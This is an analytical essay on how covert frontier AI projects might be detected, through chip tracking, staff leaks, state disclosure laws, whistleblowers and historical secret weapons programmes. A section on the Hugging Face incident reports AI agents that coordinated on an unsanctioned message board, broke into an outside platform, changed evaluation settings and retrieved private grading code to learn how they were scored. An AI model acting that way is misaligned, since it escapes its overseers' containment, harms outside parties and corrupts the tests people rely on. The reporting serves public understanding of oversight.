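The larger cases left traces that somebody could have spotted by comparing records of chip orders with records of data centre capacity. Grunewald notes that the $2.5 billion of servers reportedly went to a firm in Bangkok and would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. In most of the alleged cases, he writes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any obvious use for and got them anyway. The orders were on record, but people were late to recognise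 what they meant.

Nvidia has since required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join its monitoring programme if they want to be official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, reports that the company stopped deliveries to the region in late November.

Smuggling is an imperfect guide to what a covert project could hide. In some ways it overstates the problem. The smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, and selling them isn't illegal in China, so the Chinese government may know where many of them are and could disclose them if it sincerely joined an agreement. But smuggling may also understate the problem, because a government buying chips for its own use would not need to advertise. Smugglers have to find customers, and Epoch AI points out that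 this makes them easier for journalists to notice.

A project can also use chips abroad without smuggling anything. Megaspeed's main business was renting chips in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which is generally legal. Epoch AI's estimate excludes such rentals. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

### How much could escape a serious search?

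An international agreement would give searchers powers that export officials lack, such as access to sales records in every participating country. Estimates from several groups of how many chips might still escape range from 10,000 to about a million H100-equivalents.

The lowest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. It guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden. The institute's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, proposes requiring owners to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and an appendix covers ways to locate existing chips.

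In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029. The covert project in this scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10,000 to 500,000 | a guess at what would escape a strict agreement |
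| AI Futures Project | about 500,000 | a covert project in a scenario set in 2029 |
| *How to Catch a GPU* | about 1 million | chips that investigators might be unable to trace to an owner |
| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million | chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 |

The first two figures overlap, but they imply very different success rates for the search. Half a million H100-equivalents would be 2.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count, but only 0.25% of the 200 million in the scenario. If searchers in 2029 missed 2.5%, five million would be hidden. The AI Futures Project is therefore much more optimistic about the search than the institute is at the upper end of its range, even though the number of chips is the same.

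The 0.25% probably differs from the project's own estimate that a search would miss 1.5% of existing chips because the two percentages are shares of different totals. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander applies the 1.5% to the cheating country's chips. Half a million would be 1.5% of about 33 million chips, so the two figures agree if China holds about a sixth of the world's stock by then.

In their summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Most of the optimism comes from this concentration, because a few thousand large sites are easy to find and contain nearly all the compute. But the figure describes where chips are now, before any treaty is in place. A government that expected an agreement could set some chips aside beforehand, and the share in large, declared sites would then depend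 partly on its honesty.

Nobody has tested any of these estimates with a real search. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of the plan's authors had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain very uncertain. The smuggling figures give some reason to doubt the lowest guesses. Epoch AI estimates that the United States lost track of 3% of the world's compute in a few years while trying to control one country's purchases.

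### Following chips from the factory

Many writers on verification would rather track chips than search for buildings. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, seven include a register of where chips are. Six also include satellites, usually as a check on the register.

Tracking chips is attractive mainly because so few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Inspectors at a small number of factories could count every new chip and record its destination, whereas searching for data centres means examining an entire country without being sure of finding them all.

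Tracking also works however few chips are in one place, because a register lists each chip separately. A satellite that can find 10,000 chips in one building may be useless for finding ten groups of 1,000. This is becoming more important as developers get better at training a single model across several sites, which makes the size of any one building a poorer guide to what a project can do.

If an agreement brought every new chip under control, searchers would only need to find the chips that already existed when it began. The hidden stock could not grow, and some of it would wear out. A secret chip factory seems unlikely for now, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even a small one would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. Inspectors would still have to check how many chips the known factories actually made, as well as their deliveries.

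The weak point is the chips that companies have already sold. No complete register of them exists, and the Megaspeed audit suggests how much work building one would take. Nvidia may also have had less reason than a treaty inspector to look hard, since Megaspeed was one of its biggest customers in the region. Ordinary graphics cards are another gap. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, and makers have sold far too many to track individually.

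New chips could report their own location. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip less than 300 kilometres away. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so the result is only as trustworthy as the key is secure. This method can confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is, but it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. If a chip stops replying, regulators learn that something may be wrong but not where to look. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discusses what such methods can and can't do against smuggling.

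Whether chipmakers could introduce this soon is disputed. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips through signals, inspections or similar means. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

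Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement, which would apply to chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. It would not cover chips that never leave the United States, so the law would do little to help China, or anyone else, find a covert project on US soil.

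## Staff, leaks and projects inside known companies

Satellites and chip registers are mostly useful for finding undeclared sites, which are facilities their owners have not disclosed to the monitors. They are much less useful for detecting undeclared activity, which is forbidden or undisclosed work at a known facility. OpenAI and Google don't hide their big data centres, but a photograph of one doesn't show what its chips are doing.

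*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that a burst of rapid progress might not affect the pace of construction, because the company would have built most of its data centres beforehand. Someone might notice that the company had far more chips than its customers could be using, but outsiders don't know how much computing each answer takes. If a company has a million chips and outsiders can say only that customers use between 50% and 80% of them, it has somewhere between 200,000 and 500,000 chips for other work. Even the exact number wouldn't prove anything unusual was going on, because every AI developer does research.

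The people who work there do know, at least in part, and they are often the best source outsiders have.

### How many people would have to keep quiet

Scher gives a range of estimates for the number of people whose skills matter to frontier AI research. Counting only the technical staff of the leading companies gives thousands. Adding every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company gives tens of millions. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

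An intelligence service could roughly follow the careers of a group that size. If twenty well-known researchers left their jobs within a few months and didn't turn up anywhere else, rivals would probably wonder where they had gone. But a company that already employs such people can move them to a new team without hiring anyone.

Researchers who stop publishing can also attract attention. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, routinely reads the scientific literature, and Scher thinks inspectors could do the same for AI. But leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so silence from their researchers is normal. Silence from a university group that used to publish every few months would be stronger evidence of a covert project.

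Leaks become more likely as a project grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year. If they act independently, the chance of a leak each year is about 10% with ten such people and 63% with a hundred, and a leak is almost certain with a thousand. Even the ten-person project has about a 40% chance of a leak over five years. Real colleagues influence one another, so the chances aren't independent, but the number of people who know still matters a great deal.

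That number may fall. Scher notes that most AI research currently needs both human experts and compute, but once AI systems can do the research, it will need only compute. This change seems to have begun. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development in August, though people still supervised all of that work.

Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. A covert project would then have to approach people who might refuse, and anyone who refused would know that somebody was recruiting.

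### Why a company might keep rapid progress secret

When *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* appeared in 2025, AI companies rarely had internal models much better than the ones they sold, because their founders liked releasing products and a famous product attracted staff and investors. The essay predicts that these reasons will weaken once AI can do AI research. A company might then gain more by using its best model to build the next one than by selling it to millions of people. It would also have more reason to fear theft, competitors and a government takeover. Or the government itself might want the secrecy, since large military projects are usually secret.

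Funding is a serious obstacle. The essay extrapolates from training costs and finds that anything from $70 million to $2 trillion is plausible for an intelligence explosion, so it takes $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. Private investors have funded projects of that size, such as the Channel Tunnel (about $21 billion in today's money) and the Gorgon gas project in Australia ($54 billion), but they knew what they were paying for. A company that wanted $50 billion for a secret AI project would have to tell some investors what it was for, or earn the money by selling weaker models. Earning it through sales is much easier for an established company than for a new one.

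A covert project needs customers less when its aim is better AI research, because the company's own researchers can supply much of the feedback. The essay argues that AI workers would make secrecy easier, because a company can restrict and monitor software far more completely than it can people.

The remaining objection is that foreign spies, particularly Chinese ones, would find out anyway, which would give a government less reason to keep the project secret. This is plausible, but a foreign intelligence service that discovered the project might not reveal it. The American public and most of Congress could then remain unaware of the project even if the Chinese government knew about it.

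One reader of the essay doubted that a secret lead would be worth much, since cheaper models from competitors can already do a lot of the same work. The reader added that if only one or two companies were capable of such a breakthrough, governments would at least know whom to watch. The essay's author replied that progress that feels smooth inside a company could look like a series of jumps from outside. If a company releases a model every six months while its research runs at three times the old speed, each release will contain what used to be 18 months of progress.

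Since then, outsiders have seen more evidence of a gap between internal and public models. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, points to the more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, all produced by an internal model. The lattice results that Anthropic published in November also came from an internal model. Both companies chose to publish, so neither is an example of a hidden project, but mathematicians learned what the models could do only when the companies were ready to tell them.

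### What companies reveal about unreleased models

In July 2025 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI that helps build AI, with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants disagreed widely about how fast such research would go, but broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for. In the scenario that would surprise governments most, research speeds up enormously inside AI companies, and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems start acting in the world.

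The workshop looked for indicators that might give earlier warning. Some were public tests of AI ability. These can give early warning because a model can usually do a task before a company relies on it to do so, but the tests are tidier than real work. There were also few or no tests of the hardest parts of research, such as deciding what to study. Other indicators came from inside the companies:

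| Sign inside a company | What it could reveal | Rating by the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| How it divides research spending between people, AI agents and compute | how much it expects AI to contribute | no special rating |
| Which researchers and engineers it hires or lays off | which jobs it expects AI to take over | no special rating |
| Whether people keep finding new research tasks that AI can't do | whether the company will go on needing researchers | no special rating |
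| How large and difficult the tasks are that it gives to AI | how much it trusts AI with research | especially valuable |
| How far its internal models are ahead of its public ones | how much outsiders are missing | easy to collect now |
| How quickly its training methods improve | whether AI is speeding up research | valuable and easy |
| What its researchers say about their work | where people are still needed | valuable and easy |

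Several of these signs would arrive late. If AI took over research within a few months, a company might sideline its researchers before its hiring changed. Toner and colleagues also warn that better data might not end the argument, because someone who expects progress to stall at the last few tasks and someone who expects it to take off could both see the same figures as support for their view.

Most of the information has to come from the companies. Toner and colleagues call what they release "patchy" and "voluntary". Collecting the information takes effort, publishing some of it would help competitors, and a company may prefer to publish figures that impress investors. Companies have released more since the workshop. Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI leads and OpenAI's account of its automated research intern both give some indication of the size of the tasks companies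 give to AI. But each company decided what to measure and when to publish, and either could stop. If one stopped after years of publishing regular figures, outsiders would have reason to ask why, though the cause could be something ordinary, such as a new legal department.

Governments can require disclosure, but Toner and colleagues report that some participants with government experience valued the companies' willingness to share information informally. A strict legal duty might make the companies' lawyers more cautious and leave officials knowing less.

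### Duties to report internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. Frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months, unless they tell the office they are adopting another reasonable schedule.

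The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, but only when they "deploy" it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A company can therefore use a model internally for a year without publishing that report.

The summaries also cover only the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company could truthfully report that this risk was low without mentioning that its research had become five times as fast. Toner and colleagues say the new transparency laws do little to reveal how automated AI research has become.

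The compute threshold is another weakness. Anthropic has said that most of its frontier models used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would put those models outside California's definition. The state's technology department has to recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a company's secret project for a federal agency might be exempt.

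The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has similar rules on internal use. It requires summaries every three months, unless the state agrees to a different schedule, and officials keep them confidential. Large developers must also file a statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day will require independent audits from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor could look for anything a company left out of its own summary.

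The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The duties it imposes include assessing and reducing risks and reporting incidents, and EU officials have been able to enforce them since August 2026 (METR, 2026). The act's requirements for a model that a company never releases are less clear. Toner and colleagues think it may not cover models that a company uses internally outside the EU, where the leading American developers do most of their work.

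Elsewhere, governments have dropped similar requirements. Bello writes that in 2025 the US government revoked an order requiring developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of compute. China's 2023 draft rules covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them.

These laws give a few officials a regular reason to ask about internal models, and they make some lies illegal. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This ban probably matters more to a company that wants to stay respectable than to one that has already decided to deceive the government. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats California's law as a first step. The state will still need better ways to evaluate models, more information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates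 AI research.

### What the break-in at Hugging Face revealed

Sometimes a company's internal work becomes public because something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

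A break-in during one OpenAI test revealed to outsiders how many agents the company was running in that test, what the agents could do together, and how badly the company had contained them. OpenAI would normally have published such details later, if at all. But one such incident is weak evidence of how fast the company's research is moving.

In another incident that month, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). The incident had no outside victim, so nobody at another company could have noticed it, and the public had to rely on OpenAI to describe it.

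California's law might not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, which mostly means that people have died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has materialised. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly raises the danger. A break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion may not qualify.

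OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California the following month to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Los Angeles Times reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, but usually long after the events.

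The attack also weakens the argument that AI workers keep secrets well. A company can monitor its agents closely and still fail to stop them from doing something conspicuous that nobody asked for. As companies get better at containing their agents, the agents will attack fewer outsiders, and the public will learn less by accident about what happens inside these companies.

### Whistleblowers

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. He suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone inside a hostile state's project would need more than money, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This might have appealed to the defectors who exposed some earlier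 weapons programmes.

An employee of an American AI company faces a different problem, because whistleblower law may not protect them if they reveal the most important secret. Toner and colleagues observe that most whistleblower protections concern illegal conduct, and no law forbids a company from making very fast progress without telling anyone.

California's law goes somewhat further. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a reasonable belief that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees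 have protection when they report that the company has broken the law, for example by publishing a misleading safety statement.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the law's protections. It is unclear exactly which employees are covered. A broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire them to test dangerous abilities. The employee also has to judge whether a danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, which is hard to estimate for a new technology. The state labour commissioner can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages.

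Some of these limits came from late amendments to California's bill, which narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from their bill altogether, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois law includes them.

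Even a protected whistleblower may not be believed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* imagines a researcher who posts online that the intelligence explosion has started. People have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that they might dismiss this one. The author is more hopeful about a report that an AI has caused real harm. A reader suggested that the researcher would need proof, such as records of the AI doing research on its own or a large body of internal correspondence, and the author became somewhat more optimistic after the discussion. Companies guard such evidence most closely, and a researcher who took it could lose their job.

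A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such cases. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

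The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them while acting in good faith. But whichever account is right, other staff will judge for themselves how risky it is to talk to outsiders. California's law offers them limited reassurance because its new protections cover reports to government authorities and to people within the company, but METR is a private organisation.

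## How secret weapons and technology programmes were found out

Archives, defectors and inspectors have since revealed which signs of many earlier secret programmes outsiders could have noticed, and how they interpreted those signs at the time. Programmes that needed physical work are a fair test of two of the premises, that such work leaves traces and that someone recognises the traces in time.

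### The Manhattan Project

At its peak in 1944 the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people, and by the end of 1945 it had cost roughly $2 billion. It built whole towns in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico. Most of its workers didn't know what they were making. Harry Truman learned the details in April 1945, after he became president, and the American public found out about the project only when the United States bombed Hiroshima that August.

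Högselius and Klüppelberg recount in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of massive British and American nuclear efforts shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, before the Manhattan Project formally existed. Spies inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, later passed on much more.

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov concluded from journals in a library that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear bomb. Flyorov, who had helped discover a new kind of radioactive decay in 1940, was serving as a lieutenant when he noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He wrote to Stalin about his conclusion. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* tells the story and remarks that someone else might not have noticed the articles were missing.

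American readers could have noticed the drop in published research too. A wartime item in TIME reported that US scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had so little new research to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. The thin journals showed that physicists had something to hide, but not how far their work had progressed. Moscow had already been warned before Flyorov's letter, and he returned to nuclear research only in 1943, after spies had confirmed the Western work.

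Germany had excellent nuclear physicists who could have drawn the same conclusion. Ten of them were prisoners in an English country house when they heard that an atomic bomb had been dropped on Hiroshima, and some at first refused to believe it. They had assumed that if they couldn't build a bomb, nobody else could.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and within two years had set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that secretly developed biological weapons. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) counts 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff, with another 15,000 people probably working at military sites. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson) also puts the whole programme at about 65,000 people but attributes only about 30,000 of them to Biopreparat.

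The Soviet biological weapons programme left many traces, some older than Biopreparat. In 1957 high-altitude photographs of an island in the Aral Sea showed more than 150 buildings, with barracks for about 1,400 people, according to the CIA's *Enigma of Soviet BW*. The Soviet army tested biological weapons there. But Smithson recounts that American analysts did not classify the island as a test site in 1965, partly because its layout didn't resemble American proving grounds. In 1986 a US intelligence booklet still called it only a "candidate".

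A much clearer sign came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, a plausible explanation because people do catch anthrax that way. Reports of the deaths reached the West through informants, including a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. According to the National Security Archive, they found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. The images and signals had been collected months earlier, but analysts saw their significance only after informants reported the deaths.

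By the mid-1980s, American reports had named at least seven military facilities and correctly concluded that the Soviets were trying to engineer new germs. But the reports had a poor reputation. Doug MacEachin, who ran arms control at the CIA, said they "went beyond the evidence too many times." Many British and American officials also believed that a country with nuclear weapons would have no use for biological ones. Davis adds that after the United States gave up its programme in 1969, Western governments closed the intelligence desks that dealt with the subject, and the people who understood it moved on or retired.

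Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. British and American experts first visited its sites in January 1991, and Russia admitted the violation in 1992. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected that year. Even then, one of the American scientists who questioned him dismissed part of his account as "sheer fantasy".

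The Soviet programme employed 65,000 people, yet it went 16 years without a senior defection, partly because secrecy rules limited who knew its purpose. At one virus institute, only about 30 of 4,200 employees had the clearance that revealed the work was offensive. If the same share applied across the programme, about 460 people knew officially, though many more must have guessed. One senior defection among 460 people in 16 years is a rate of roughly one in 7,000 per person per year, far below the 1% a year that seems a modest assumption for leaks from a company. The scientists also lived under constant surveillance, few could travel abroad, and no Soviet newspaper would have printed their story. An American AI company has much less control over its staff, but a government project in an authoritarian state might have nearly as much.

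### Iraq's import records

Iraq's biological weapons programme was tiny by comparison, with about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians by Smithson's estimate. It restarted in 1983 after an earlier attempt faded. Israeli and American intelligence agencies suspected it by the late 1980s and correctly identified one research site, but they missed Al Hakam, a dedicated production plant in the desert south of Baghdad, despite its heavy security. Coalition aircraft did not destroy Al Hakam in the 1991 Gulf War, but they did destroy a baby milk factory that had no part in the programme.

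After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological weapons and sent inspectors from the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check. Iraq denied that it had ever had an offensive programme. *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists account based on UN documents, describes how the inspectors showed that it had.

In the autumn of 1994, inspectors tried to account for everything Iraq had bought that could be used to grow bacteria. In 1988 alone, an Iraqi government agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of bacterial nutrients. Iraq said they were for hospital laboratories, but all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the order would have lasted almost two centuries. The manufacturer guaranteed the nutrients for four or five years. They had also arrived in large drums, whereas hospitals need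 small packets because an opened package soon spoils. Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that inspectors found 22 tonnes unused, and that Iraq said hospitals had consumed the rest.

The inspectors interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and confronted the government with their conclusions in February 1995. In March, Iraq declared that its programme had consisted of ten people doing defensive research. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* dates Iraq's first admission of an offensive programme to 1 July, though Iraq still denied having filled any weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, the general who had supervised all of Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Nine days later, Iraq withdrew its latest account and admitted that it had filled weapons.

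The paperwork showed that Iraq had an offensive programme, but inspectors learned how far it had gone only after an insider, Kamel, left. A 1999 report to the United Nations divided their whole disarmament effort into the periods before and after his departure, because a large collection of documents came to light afterwards.

Iraq's neighbours learned about its biological weapons far too late. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 war began, though it never used them. Inspectors then needed four years to get Iraq to admit this, even though it had just lost a war and they could visit its laboratories, question its scientists and ask foreign suppliers what they had sold.

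### Weapons that Iraq no longer had

Iraq's lies in the early 1990s made its later denials hard to believe, even when they were true. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq's biological programme was active, and that it was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. The Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the United Nations in February 2003 that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories. The United States and its allies invaded the following month. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no active biological weapons programme and no credible evidence for the mobile laboratories.

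The claim about the laboratories had come from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence handled him and gave American officers almost no direct access to him. A British claim that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes of an order also relied on a single uncorroborated source, according to Smithson.

In 2005 a US presidential commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that analysts had started by assuming Iraq still had weapons and had in effect demanded proof that it didn't. In one case, satellites began photographing suspected chemical weapons sites more often. Analysts saw more suspicious activity in the extra photographs and concluded that activity had increased.

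A US Senate committee had reached similar conclusions in 2004, finding that most of the main judgements either overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. Britain's official inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, concluded in 2016 that the government had presented its judgements about the threat "with a certainty that was not justified."

Analysts had some reason to be suspicious, because they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and Iraq had deceived inspectors for years. But this history led them to treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment, so no search could have cleared Iraq. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections without finding a revived programme. Hussein Kamel had told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. This was true, but people paid more attention to the lies his defection had exposed.

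Anyone looking for a covert AI project could make the same mistake. A government convinced that its rival had hidden data centres might mistake every cold store with a large cooling system for one, and it would have trouble saying what evidence could change its mind.

### Natanz and al-Kibar

Iran began building a uranium enrichment plant near Natanz in about 2000 (Carnegie Endowment, 2003) or in 2001 (Iran Watch). Enrichment can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The main halls were underground, with room for about 50,000 enrichment centrifuges. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed the site in August 2002, and Iran acknowledged it the following February.

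Iranian exiles usually get the credit for revealing Iran's secret nuclear plant, but American analysts probably knew about it first. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear weapons policy, cites a December 2002 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs that the analysts had suspected the plant for about a year, based on satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. In mid-2002 they gave its coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Arms Control Wonk (2007) points out that the exiles announced the right place but were wrong about what it was for.

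The announcement still mattered because it let others investigate. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a private research group in Washington, used it to find and buy commercial satellite images of Natanz and a second site near Arak. ISIS reported in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* that the Arak site appeared to be a plant for making heavy water, which some reactors use. A private group could confirm within months what a government had kept to itself, but only after it had been told where to look.

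Syria's reactor at al-Kibar shows how little a satellite image may reveal even when analysts have found the right building. American officials described the case in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). Contacts between Syria and North Korean nuclear specialists had probably begun by 1997, and construction started in about 2001. By 2003 the Americans thought the contacts were probably nuclear, but they didn't know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in eastern Syria. They searched satellite images of the region and found a large building near the Euphrates that they couldn't identify.

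The building's exterior was already complete, and Syria had disguised its shape. The officials said it had no visible features that would identify it as a reactor, such as a large cooling system. In the spring of 2007 they obtained dozens of photographs taken with a handheld camera, some from inside the building during construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images, and the interior photographs showed a reactor very similar to one in North Korea.

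Robert Gates, who was US defence secretary at the time, writes in *Duty* (2014) that the United States learned about the reactor from Israel, and calls this "a significant failure" by American intelligence. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, when it was nearly finished but had no fuel in it. Officials thought the reactor could have started operating at any time, though it probably needed weeks or months of testing first.

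The failure in Iraq also affected the response. The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* argues that American intelligence agencies were unwilling to support another major military operation that relied mainly on intelligence. Many outsiders were also doubtful. According to NTI, sceptics after the bombing included Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. His agency concluded only in 2011 that the building had very probably been a reactor.

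### China's lithography prototype

The most recent case is China's effort to build its own extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machine. The United States has worked since 2018 to keep ASML's machines out of the country. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a working prototype early that year. The prototype was cruder than ASML's machines and filled almost an entire factory floor. It generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

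The prototype was part of a six-year national effort involving thousands of engineers at Huawei, other companies and state institutes. Some of the most important recruits had worked at ASML. They used false names inside the laboratory, and teams elsewhere in the effort didn't know about one another's work.

Plenty of evidence was public before the story appeared. Chinese institutes had advertised for lithography researchers at "uncapped" salaries, and a former head of light source technology at ASML was leading a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on such light sources in 18 months. Auction sites listed old ASML equipment. Anyone who put this together could have concluded that China was trying to build such a machine, which was no secret, but it would have been much harder to tell that one was already running. In April 2025, when the prototype already existed, ASML's chief executive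 said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

Reuters established that the prototype existed by talking to people who knew about the project, and used patents, policy documents and auction listings to support parts of the story. The report's central claims rely on two anonymous sources, though others confirmed some details. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) quotes a China watcher calling the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. Western intelligence agencies may have known earlier and kept quiet, as the Americans did about Natanz.

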